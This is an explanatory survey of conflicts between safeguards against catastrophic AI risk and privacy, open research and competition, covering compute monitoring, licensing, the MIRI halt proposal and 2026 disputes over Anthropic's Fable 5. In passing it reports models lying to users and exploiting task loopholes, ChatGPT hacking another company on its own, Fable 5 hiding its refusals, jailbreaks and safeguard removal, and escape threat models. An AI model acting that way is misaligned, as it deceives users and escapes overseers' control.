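# Conflicts between safeguards against catastrophic AI risk and privacy, open research and competition

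## The safeguards and the values they can cost

AI companies, governments and researchers have proposed many measures to stop AI from causing a catastrophe, and some are already in force. In this debate, catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, collapse of vital systems or permanent loss of human control. The measures can also do harm, for example by exposing what people do with their computers or shielding a large company from smaller rivals. People who agree that the danger is real still disagree about which of these harms to accept.

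On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the only way to comply was to switch both models off for every customer. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defended the order as a response to Anthropic's refusal of a reasonable safety request (his post is reproduced in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, by the blogger thezvi). Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, called it an exercise of arbitrary power. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

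### The measures

Most proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons to treat them differently from other software: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is widely used, and copies can spread quickly beyond anyone's control.

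Monitoring of chips and training runs focuses on compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model, which engineers often count in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). Data and algorithms are harder to police because they are easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, and that training a frontier model takes thousands of them in a large, power-hungry data centre. A government that knows where the chips are and who is starting a very large training run has a chance to notice a dangerous project early. Many monitoring rules would apply only when training compute reaches a set amount, called a compute threshold. Belfield (2024) described 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for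 AI*. The threshold serves as a proxy for danger because regulators often learn what a model can do only after training.

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to verify who its customers are and sometimes to report them. Banks have long followed such rules. In AI, the rule could apply to a cloud company that rents out chips or a developer that sells access to a model. Its purpose is to keep anyone from anonymously training a dangerous system or using one in an attack.

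Licensing makes it unlawful to develop or release a model without official permission. Belfield compared such approval with what regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Pre-release review is a wider term for government testing of a model before its public release, whether or not the law makes the developer wait for permission. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary vetting of advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The executive order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, but critics cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) thought the export controls still amounted to licensing.

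A developer can also choose restricted release, giving a model only to selected users. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes how Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations and offered the public Fable 5, a version with strict safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. The hope is that defenders can repair software flaws before attackers get a tool that finds them.

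Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run them and modify them. The case for limiting the release of such models is that nobody can recall the parameters once others have copied them, and the publisher cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics processor.

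Whether a limit is worth having depends partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) acknowledges that if comparable capabilities are already widespread, controlling one more model imposes burdens and denies a determined adversary very little. But Hoefer also acknowledges that a government that waits for proof that a capability is new may act too late, because it cannot take the capability back.

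Restricted release and limits on open weights are both forms of nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability in few hands. The alternative is resilience, which means strengthening society's defences on the assumption that the capability will spread. A government can pursue both at once. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may do more to delay a capability's spread than to prevent it, and they want society to use the delay to build defences.

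Finally, companies could agree among themselves to slow down. In an essay of 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that safety research has time to catch up. The company would not pause alone because, it argued, less cautious developers would close the gap. An agreement would remove that concern, but it could violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back.

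### Privacy, research and competition

Privacy covers what people compute, what they ask a model, and whether they can do either anonymously. Anonymity matters to someone asking a chatbot about an illness or a dispute with an employer. People now use computers in nearly every part of life, so records of that use can reveal a great deal. Sastry and colleagues note that companies similarly want to protect their trade secrets. Safeguards adopted by companies, as well as by governments, can reduce privacy. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Masnick (2026) reported on the technology site Techdirt that large customers had previously been able to negotiate for no retention, and that the change scared some of them away.

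Freedom to research and publish includes building models, probing other people's models for faults, and releasing the results. The most common legal term in this area is prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication as opposed to punishment afterwards. Companies can also restrict this freedom. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to refuse help with tasks relevant to developing frontier models, and at first intended to hide those refusals from users. It dropped the secrecy after a backlash from AI developers and researchers. Anthropic said it set the limit because it was concerned about accelerating AI development. The Center for AI Safety noted that critics suspected Anthropic did not want its model to help competitors.

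That suspicion concerns competition, the ability of new companies to enter a market and of customers to leave established ones. The danger is usually called entrenchment, which means protecting established companies from competitors, whether intentionally or not. A large developer can afford a licence application that would bankrupt a start-up. Belfield answers that a high compute threshold covers only a few very rich companies, for which compliance costs a small fraction of what training does. That holds as long as the threshold stays above the amount of compute smaller companies use.

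Each measure puts some of these values at more risk than others:

| Measure | Intended protection | Value most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of chips and training runs | No secret training of dangerous models | Privacy, including trade secrets |
| Identity checks (KYC) | No anonymous access for dangerous users | Privacy, especially anonymity |
| Licensing and pre-release review | Discovery of dangers before the public gets a model | Freedom to publish; competition |
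| Restricted release | Time for defenders to prepare | Freedom to research; competition |
| Limits on open weights | No irreversible spread of dangerous capabilities | Freedom to research and publish; competition |
| Agreements to slow down | Time for safety work, without a race | Competition |

Reducing the harm to one value can also increase the harm to another. Hoefer points out that Anthropic shut out its American customers in June because it could not reliably screen users by nationality. With such checks it could have kept serving them, but every user would have had to prove citizenship. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, whose reaction thezvi also reproduced, objected to that prospect and asked how the government meant to verify everyone who used the model.

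### Two camps, and people who fit neither

Writers on AI policy often sort people and organisations into two camps. The catastrophe-focused camp's first priority is preventing a catastrophe, while the harm-focused camp puts first the harm that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuses and corporate power. Academics tend to speak of "AI safety" and "AI ethics". *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a 2026 comparison of the two research literatures, found that their vocabularies differ, with ethics papers focusing on algorithmic bias, fairness, working conditions and the environment, and terms for catastrophic risk appearing only in safety papers.

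The Center for AI Safety, a catastrophe-focused nonprofit, pointed out that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public. If Fable's safeguards were easy to defeat, the center reasoned, Fable could pose the kind of foreseeable danger that might lead a government to intervene if it came from any other technology. The harm-focused camp looks first at who is responsible. Thinking in Public's *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026), a blog post compiled from answers to journalists, calls headlines about AI "taking control" irresponsible because they draw attention away from the people in charge and towards something nobody can hold to account. On this view, an AI agent has only the money, computing power and access rights that people grant it, and releasing one with broad permissions and no oversight is a failure of governance. The post calls for enforceable limits, like a 30 km/h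 speed limit outside a school, so the camps do not divide into supporters and opponents of regulation.

Concern about catastrophic risk is also compatible with concern about current harms and corporate power. Anderljung and colleagues, who wrote about severe future dangers, also called for urgent action on the risks of current systems. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risk, told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that regulation should never come from industry, a view that critics of corporate power could also hold. *What Is AI Safety?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that the field should draw no sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms.

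The public also combines support for safeguards with suspicion of AI companies' motives. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 US adults in late June. It reported that 81% would let the government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, and that 43% thought AI companies' own proposals for regulation were designed mainly to benefit the companies. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% must hold both views. The survey is weaker evidence about trade-offs, because the question about blocking treated the risk as established and mentioned no drawbacks.

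Two other groups do not fully belong to either camp. Civil libertarians are concerned mainly with limiting state power, and they distrust identity checks and prior restraint whatever danger the state cites. Anti-monopolists are concerned mainly with concentrated private power. They may welcome heavy obligations on the largest AI companies but still oppose a licence that only those companies could obtain. Masnick shares some of both groups' concerns. In one article, he condemned the June shutdown for its lack of due process and accused Anthropic of asking the government to build it a "regulatory moat".

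### Real and apparent conflicts

Many critics of the June order did not object in principle to government power over AI models. Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, wanted Congress to pass an AI framework, but complained that the order was sudden, unexplained and legally doubtful. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. AI Village, a group of security researchers, helped to draft an open letter against the order, but its *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) accepts that states have a right to regulate their companies. A better procedure would meet much of this criticism without making anyone less safe, but not all of it, because a government sometimes has good reason to keep the details of a vulnerability secret. Even Frazier accepts that officials must withhold information in many cases.

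A conflict between safety and another value is only apparent if a better-designed safeguard would give the same protection with less harm to that value, and real if every design trades one against the other. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing are an example of an apparent conflict. A rule that covered every customer would expose information about millions of people, but Sastry and colleagues argue that checking only the direct buyers of very large amounts of AI compute, who are the ones able to train a frontier model, would place almost no privacy burden on consumers. They also describe hardware and software that could tell a regulator whether a computation complied with the rules, perhaps in a single bit of information, and reveal nothing else. They add the condition "if feasible and secure", and until such tools are built, they can't protect people living under a law already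 in force.

Open weights are a harder case because a publisher cannot let people modify a model without also letting them remove its safeguards. If the model has a dangerous capability that people cannot get elsewhere, there is a real conflict between openness and safety. Data retention probably also creates a real conflict with privacy, at least in part. A company might not need to keep conversations for a full 30 days, but without some retention its investigators would have no past conversations to examine.

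A conflict can also change from one kind to the other. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost at least $100 million in early 2024, more than any university laboratory or start-up could afford. High-end AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. Rules that applied only at that scale barely affected ordinary people. But each year, better algorithms and cheaper hardware make any given capability affordable to smaller buyers. To keep monitoring everyone who can build a model with that capability, a regulator must keep lowering the compute threshold, which would bring in start-ups and universities first and perhaps one day people with gaming computers. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would spare all these groups, but the regulator would no longer be monitoring the capability that seemed dangerous a few years earlier.

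## The case for accepting costs to prevent a catastrophe

People who focus on catastrophic risk are willing to accept wider monitoring and some other drawbacks because they think some AI capabilities could cause irreversible mass harm. They argue that competing companies will do too little to prevent this harm and that courts could not repair it afterwards. They also argue that a government could restrict only a few developers and leave almost everyone else alone, because building a frontier model requires scarce chips and a very large data centre, and few developers have both.

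This argument supports controls on a small number of actors. Some members of the camp now want much broader controls, which require additional arguments.

### Irreversible harm

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to prepare for severe risks to public safety, although they did not think the models then in use posed such risks. They reasoned that users and later modifications can bring out abilities that the developer never noticed. One severe risk they described was a personal assistant that could design a pathogen able to cause a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and order its manufacture by itself. They also cited an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The experiment showed how easily people can turn a useful system to a harmful purpose, although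 someone would still have to make the chemical and spread it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), is more worried about losing control of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four members of its governance team, argues that humanity could probably survive even an unprecedented attack or war, but not an AI able to disempower it permanently. Training, rather than line-by-line programming, determines a model's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation. Jailbreaks still work on current models, which also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their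 developers' efforts. The MIRI team reasons that if developers cannot fix these faults, they are not on track to control a much more capable system.

The faults are well documented, but predicting human extinction from them is an extrapolation, and experts disagree about it. In a 2023 survey that the MIRI team cites, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task, while most put it lower. The MIRI team thinks that even a 10% chance would justify a halt, but that judgment depends on how one weighs a possible disaster against costs that are certain.

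### Why companies and courts may not be enough

A company that delays a model for more testing bears the full cost of the delay, but if the model helped cause a pandemic, most of the harm would fall on other people. If rivals do not wait, the company also loses customers. Anderljung and colleagues supported voluntary standards as a first step, but expected that they would not be enough for frontier models.

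The MIRI team cites statements by the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, and Elon Musk of xAI has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. These statements suggest that belief in the danger does not by itself make a company stop, though they are also consistent with each leader thinking that his own company will be more careful than the others. Companies do sometimes give up revenue for safety, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos 5, but the argument still holds if competition limits how much revenue they can afford to give up.

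Governments face a similar problem. The MIRI team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

Legislators often prefer to let people act and then fine or tax them for the harm they cause. Sastry and colleagues accept this as the normal approach but make an exception for harm so large that nobody could pay for it. Bankrupting a company would not compensate for millions of deaths. A court order also cannot recall a model once people have copied it. In February 2023, Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites in breach of the terms.

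Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests a risk of large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate. They suggested initially exempting every model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, to avoid burdening small and academic developers. Above that threshold, a licence might have to cover development as well as release, because a model could be stolen before its release.

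### A few places to apply control

Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs. The MIRI team, which collected these figures, says that a data centre with the computing capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, is hard to hide because of its size and power demand. Intelligence agencies could probably find one with the capacity of 10,000, but the search may become quite difficult below 100. The team also estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

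These chokepoints help much less with small specialised models. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. A dangerous biological model could be just as small. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, allowed for this by setting the reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so control over large data centres does little once a dangerous model has leaked.

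### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Scarce inputs may not protect the world from every dangerous technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far through luck.

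His main illustration is "easy nukes", a scenario in which a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make an atomic bomb. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the scenario, the physicists who first discovered the easy method could have tried to keep it secret, but others would have rediscovered it. A government could have closed every physics department, but the dismissed staff would have speculated about the reason. After the first cities were destroyed, the police could have used informants and frequent home raids to confiscate glass and batteries, and still missed some.

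The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, and the world can't reliably solve its gravest coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

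Punishment would not deter people who are willing to ruin their own lives, so the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones round the neck. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world GDP.

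Bostrom calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The possibility that it is true is a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that reason grows with the probability. He also warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, that people could stop saying anything unconventional, and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. He does not decide whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, and he suggests starting with partial measures such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

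Bostrom also considers building a surveillance system early and leaving it mostly unused, because it would take years to build and the warning of a black ball might come only hours or days ahead. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be a risk even if nobody intended to turn the key, but says the risk might be worth taking.

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom is advocating worldwide surveillance. One Effective Altruism Forum commenter, who wrote *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, maintained that he explicitly does if black balls of this kind exist. The disputed sentence describes what civilisation would need for a general capacity to deal with such inventions. Someone could accept that protection would require surveillance and still judge the sacrifice too great. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had seen no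 data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and he warned against basing policy on extreme cases.

No one can learn from a thought experiment whether dangerous AI will be hard or easy to make. If it stays as hard to make as a real atomic bomb, governments can focus their controls on a few factories and data centres. If it becomes as easy to make as the bomb Bostrom imagines, those controls will fail and only something like his Panopticon could replace them. Much of the camp's policy is meant to keep dangerous AI hard to make.

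### Deterrence or a halt

Two proposals from 2025 take the danger equally seriously but differ over whether to stop AI development. The first, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect voluntary pauses to fail because governments see AI as a route to military dominance, so they rely on deterrence instead. If one country seemed close to dominance through AI, or to losing control of its system, rivals could covertly degrade its training runs or bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no country would try for dominance. The three authors call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already roughly describes the position of the leading powers.

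The rest of the strategy is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthen the countries that adopt it. Governments would track advanced chips, protect the parameters of the most capable models from theft, and give companies incentives to detect malicious users. They would also build chip factories at home and adopt AI in their armed forces. Ordinary research could continue. The drawback is a permanent threat of sabotage, and the argument that this arrangement would be stable rests on an analogy with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that watching rival projects and defining when to escalate are problems with no purely technical solution.

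The MIRI team wants a halt, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The team has written a full draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China, and calls its numbers best guesses. The main limits are:

| Activity | Rule under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
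| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Owning a cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The prohibition starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the exemption threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not substantially retrain them. The agreement would allow exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

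Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to perform 10^24. The team chose sixteen to spare hobbyists. Very few individuals own that many chips, though a university laboratory or start-up might. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would count as a cluster, and governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and start monitoring them. Owners of large data centres could keep their chips where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs to a larger facility and use them remotely.

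Before a training run in the middle band, the developer would have to disclose all its code and give international staff supervised access to all its data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. Every declared facility would have inspectors, cameras and power monitoring to check what the chips were doing. If the checks could not give enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

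The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. If it prohibited research outright, it would ban funding, teaching and publishing that research too. Officials could interview researchers who had worked in these fields and monitor where they were employed. If a country persisted in dangerous development, whether or not it had signed, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and as a last resort use military force against its AI hardware.

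The MIRI team calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defends these because algorithms are improving so quickly. The computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 16 H100s to train today would take only one in about two and a half years. The team doubts that inspectors could monitor such training once home computers can do it, and thinks it would be wrong to try. In effect, the draft would limit some freedom of research to avoid a much greater loss of privacy.

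Delaying an agreement would make it more intrusive. In August 2025, the team judged that merely running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so the draft concentrates on training. The team warned that once models could largely automate AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people use them, which would be more invasive. Models have become much more capable since then, so an agreement signed now might need to be more intrusive than the published draft.

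### The camp's own limits

Sastry and colleagues warned that governments could also use control of compute to infringe civil liberties, "prop up the powerful" and entrench authoritarian regimes. Central records of who computes what would attract thieves, and companies might try to turn the regulator's power to their own advantage. They proposed five limits:

- Governments should leave small-scale computing and chips not designed for AI alone.
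- They should collect as little private information as possible, using privacy-preserving technology where it exists.
- They should use controls on compute only where it would be too late to act after the harm.
- They should review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, and relax rules that have become too strict as well as tighten loose ones.
- They should write safeguards into law, including limits on what regulators may ask for, judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

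Anderljung and colleagues similarly worried that regulators would gradually widen their definition of a dangerous capability. They suggested that legislatures prevent this by specifying what a regulator must consider. To reduce the advantage of large companies, they proposed subsidies to help smaller ones comply and restrictions on officials taking jobs at companies they had regulated.

The MIRI draft keeps to some of these limits. It exempts home computers, requires secure handling of data and protects whistleblowers. But when Sastry and colleagues promised to leave small-scale computing alone, they meant computing below a threshold that no university laboratory or start-up could reach. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 chips is low enough to cover many of them. The claim that safeguards would burden only a few actors is therefore true of the 2023 and 2024 proposals but much less true of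 this one.

### When the safeguard is the danger

Some people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe object that the harshest safeguards could cause one too. Whoever controlled the world's supply of AI chips would hold enormous power, and a government that abused it might become impossible to remove. Bostrom counts the permanent ruin of humanity's future as an existential catastrophe, as well as extinction, so a permanent dictatorship could qualify by the standard that advocates of safeguards use themselves. The danger is greater if democracy is already weakening when the controls begin.

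Supporters of chip controls often compare chips to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. Sastry and colleagues use the comparison but call it imperfect, because AI has a wider variety of uses. A government can account for the uranium in a power station without learning anything about the homes that use the electricity, but to check that a data centre is not training a forbidden model, it has to learn something about what the centre's customers are doing. Better hardware might reduce what it learns to a yes or no, but the MIRI team expects reliable versions to take another two to five years to develop. This privacy concern applies much less to export controls or identity checks on very large buyers, which require far less knowledge of what people compute.

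Enforcement could also go wrong. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might start the kind of war that the agreement was meant to prevent. The MIRI draft tries to limit this risk by requiring proportionate force and forbidding permanent occupation. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even an AI system that had escaped control, could misuse a mechanism for switching chips off remotely.

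The MIRI team replies that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys the company, the team expects between one and ten people to control the most powerful technology, with little public oversight. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that if only one state has superintelligence, it could create an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Bostrom adds that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one from being started in a panic.

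This reply is persuasive if the only alternatives are a halt and an unrestrained race. It is weaker against someone who prefers the licensing and limited monitoring that Anderljung and Sastry described, because those would also put the leading companies under public oversight while giving the state much less new power. To reject that option, the MIRI team has to rely on its other claim, that no regulator yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

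The team also suggests that multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency would keep governments from misusing an agreement. But multilateral control would protect countries from each other better than it would protect citizens from their own governments. Chinese inspectors would want to find out whether the United States was secretly training a forbidden model, but they would have little reason to object if American officials used the same records against a domestic critic.

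## The case from present harms and corporate power

People who focus on AI's present harms worry a great deal that officials would use safety records against a domestic critic. They usually want more regulation of AI companies than exists now, but they object to safeguards that would extend surveillance or let the leading companies decide what is safe. They reason from harm that has already happened, and they regard concentrated corporate power as a cause of both that harm and any future disaster.

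### Harm to identifiable people

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argued that the harms of AI are already present and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

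In Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter benefited FLI's supporters and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

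The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has since developed the argument furthest. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) wrote that AI "is predominantly used on us, not by us". A bank, employer or government agency chooses the system, and the people it is used on often cannot see how it works, opt out or get a mistake corrected. They drew on more than a decade of evidence from fields such as banking, hiring and criminal justice. They considered immigration enforcement the clearest example of coercive use, because officials there often violated legal norms even before they had AI.

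Identifiable victims also make regulation easier to test. A court can examine what happened to a particular person, and a regulator can later check whether a rule reduced the number of such cases. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states still have to prove the allegations, but they can use records of real conversations, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened.

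People focused on catastrophic risk would reply that some harms are too large to put off acting until they happen. Those focused on present harms can accept this and still object when lawmakers treat a possible disaster as a reason to postpone help for people AI is already hurting.

### Who would be watched

A second premise is that governments and employers tend to use new monitoring powers first on people they already watch. Brennan and her co-authors accuse technology leaders of "raiding citizen data under the guise of efficiency" while breaking up parts of the US federal government. People had given the state that data for other purposes. Myers West's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, given to a US Senate committee in June 2026, said that AI had increased the surveillance of workers, consumers and small businesses and given others more control over their lives.

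These complaints are about AI as a tool of surveillance, and they do not show that an agency has misused records collected for AI safety. But it is reasonable to extend them to safeguards. If a cloud company has to give the government its customers' names to help prevent a biological attack, immigration officers or the police may later want the same list. A legal limit on sharing would help only as long as officials obeyed it and legislators kept it.

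This is a strong argument against identifying everyone who rents a chip or talks to a chatbot, but a weak one against checks limited to the few companies able to train a frontier model.

### Who defines the danger

The third premise is that people who warn of catastrophe gain influence over the rules, and that many of them run or work for AI companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. *AI's False Gods* (2025), a chapter of the same AI Now Institute report, calls it "the argument to end all arguments". If AGI is about to arrive, almost any investment seems justified, and any other use of the money or of lawmakers' time seems minor.

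According to the chapter, warnings about extinction often attract investment and users just as promises of a cure for cancer do, because both portray AI as immensely powerful. The warnings have also encouraged the idea of an arms race with China and contributed to increasingly aggressive export controls. They have narrowed the policy debate to whether AI development should go faster or slower. In that debate, nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms, have less influence than the people who build the models.

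Kak and Myers West of AI Now had earlier called the US Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI a "stalling tactic" that diverted momentum for regulation into closed meetings dominated by industry. Suspicion of the companies' influence now extends beyond campaigners. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

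A company's interest in a warning is a good reason to check it, but does not make it false. AI Now's 2025 chapter also relied on the claim that AI was much weaker than companies said. It referred to "the shallowness of today's AI models" and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Those doubts about capability are now much harder to sustain. In July 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). That was evidence that frontier models could be dangerous, and it did not depend on a chief executive's word.

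The argument about influence still holds, because a company can give an accurate warning without deserving a special role in writing the rules. AI Now has continued to distinguish between dangers. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separated real safety concerns from extinction claims she considered unsubstantiated in November 2026, and recommended established risk assessment methods.

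### "Open" and "safe"

Two letters in July 2026 seemed to offer governments opposite policies. In the first, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others called for wider adoption of open-weight models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed four days later, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They feared that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that research.

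*Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026), published on the news site Truthout, argues that the two letters point towards the same future, and that a government could follow both and end up with AI everywhere and a few dominant developers. The first letter would make it easier to build AI into every part of the economy and public life. The second could make the few companies that develop frontier models indispensable, both for defining the dangers and for writing the rules meant to restrain them.

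Some of the world's largest companies support openness, which is a useful objection to treating it as the natural opposite of corporate power. Scott's account of the employees' letter is more speculative. The signatories did not ask for their employers to write the rules, and they said that society at large, as well as industry and government, might need the option to buy time. But only a few companies have direct experience of building frontier models, so a government without its own experts would probably depend on them. Publicly funding independent inspectors would answer much of Scott's objection without abandoning the attempt to slow development.

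### Power as a cause of catastrophe

The fourth premise connects present harm with future danger. Brennan and colleagues argue that a few companies control the computing power, data and skilled staff needed to build large models, as well as the routes to customers. Newer companies depend on them too, with Microsoft backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backing Anthropic. Although Brennan and colleagues doubt AI's abilities, they consider this concentration harmful "whether or not the technology even works well", because it lets the companies reshape work and public services without answering to the people affected.

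Myers West told the senators that the same companies put everyone else at risk. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. OpenAI had promised more than $1 trillion in deals with other AI companies and chipmakers, many of which also had deals with one another. If OpenAI's revenue falls short, it will be unable to pay them, and the losses could spread. She partly blamed market concentration and a perceived race to build AGI, and asked Congress and financial regulators to intervene before an economic crisis.

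She feared an economic disaster, but the camp focused on catastrophic risk makes the same complaint about pandemics, that competing companies impose risks on other people. The two camps are more likely to disagree about whether the government should supervise the companies or reduce their power.

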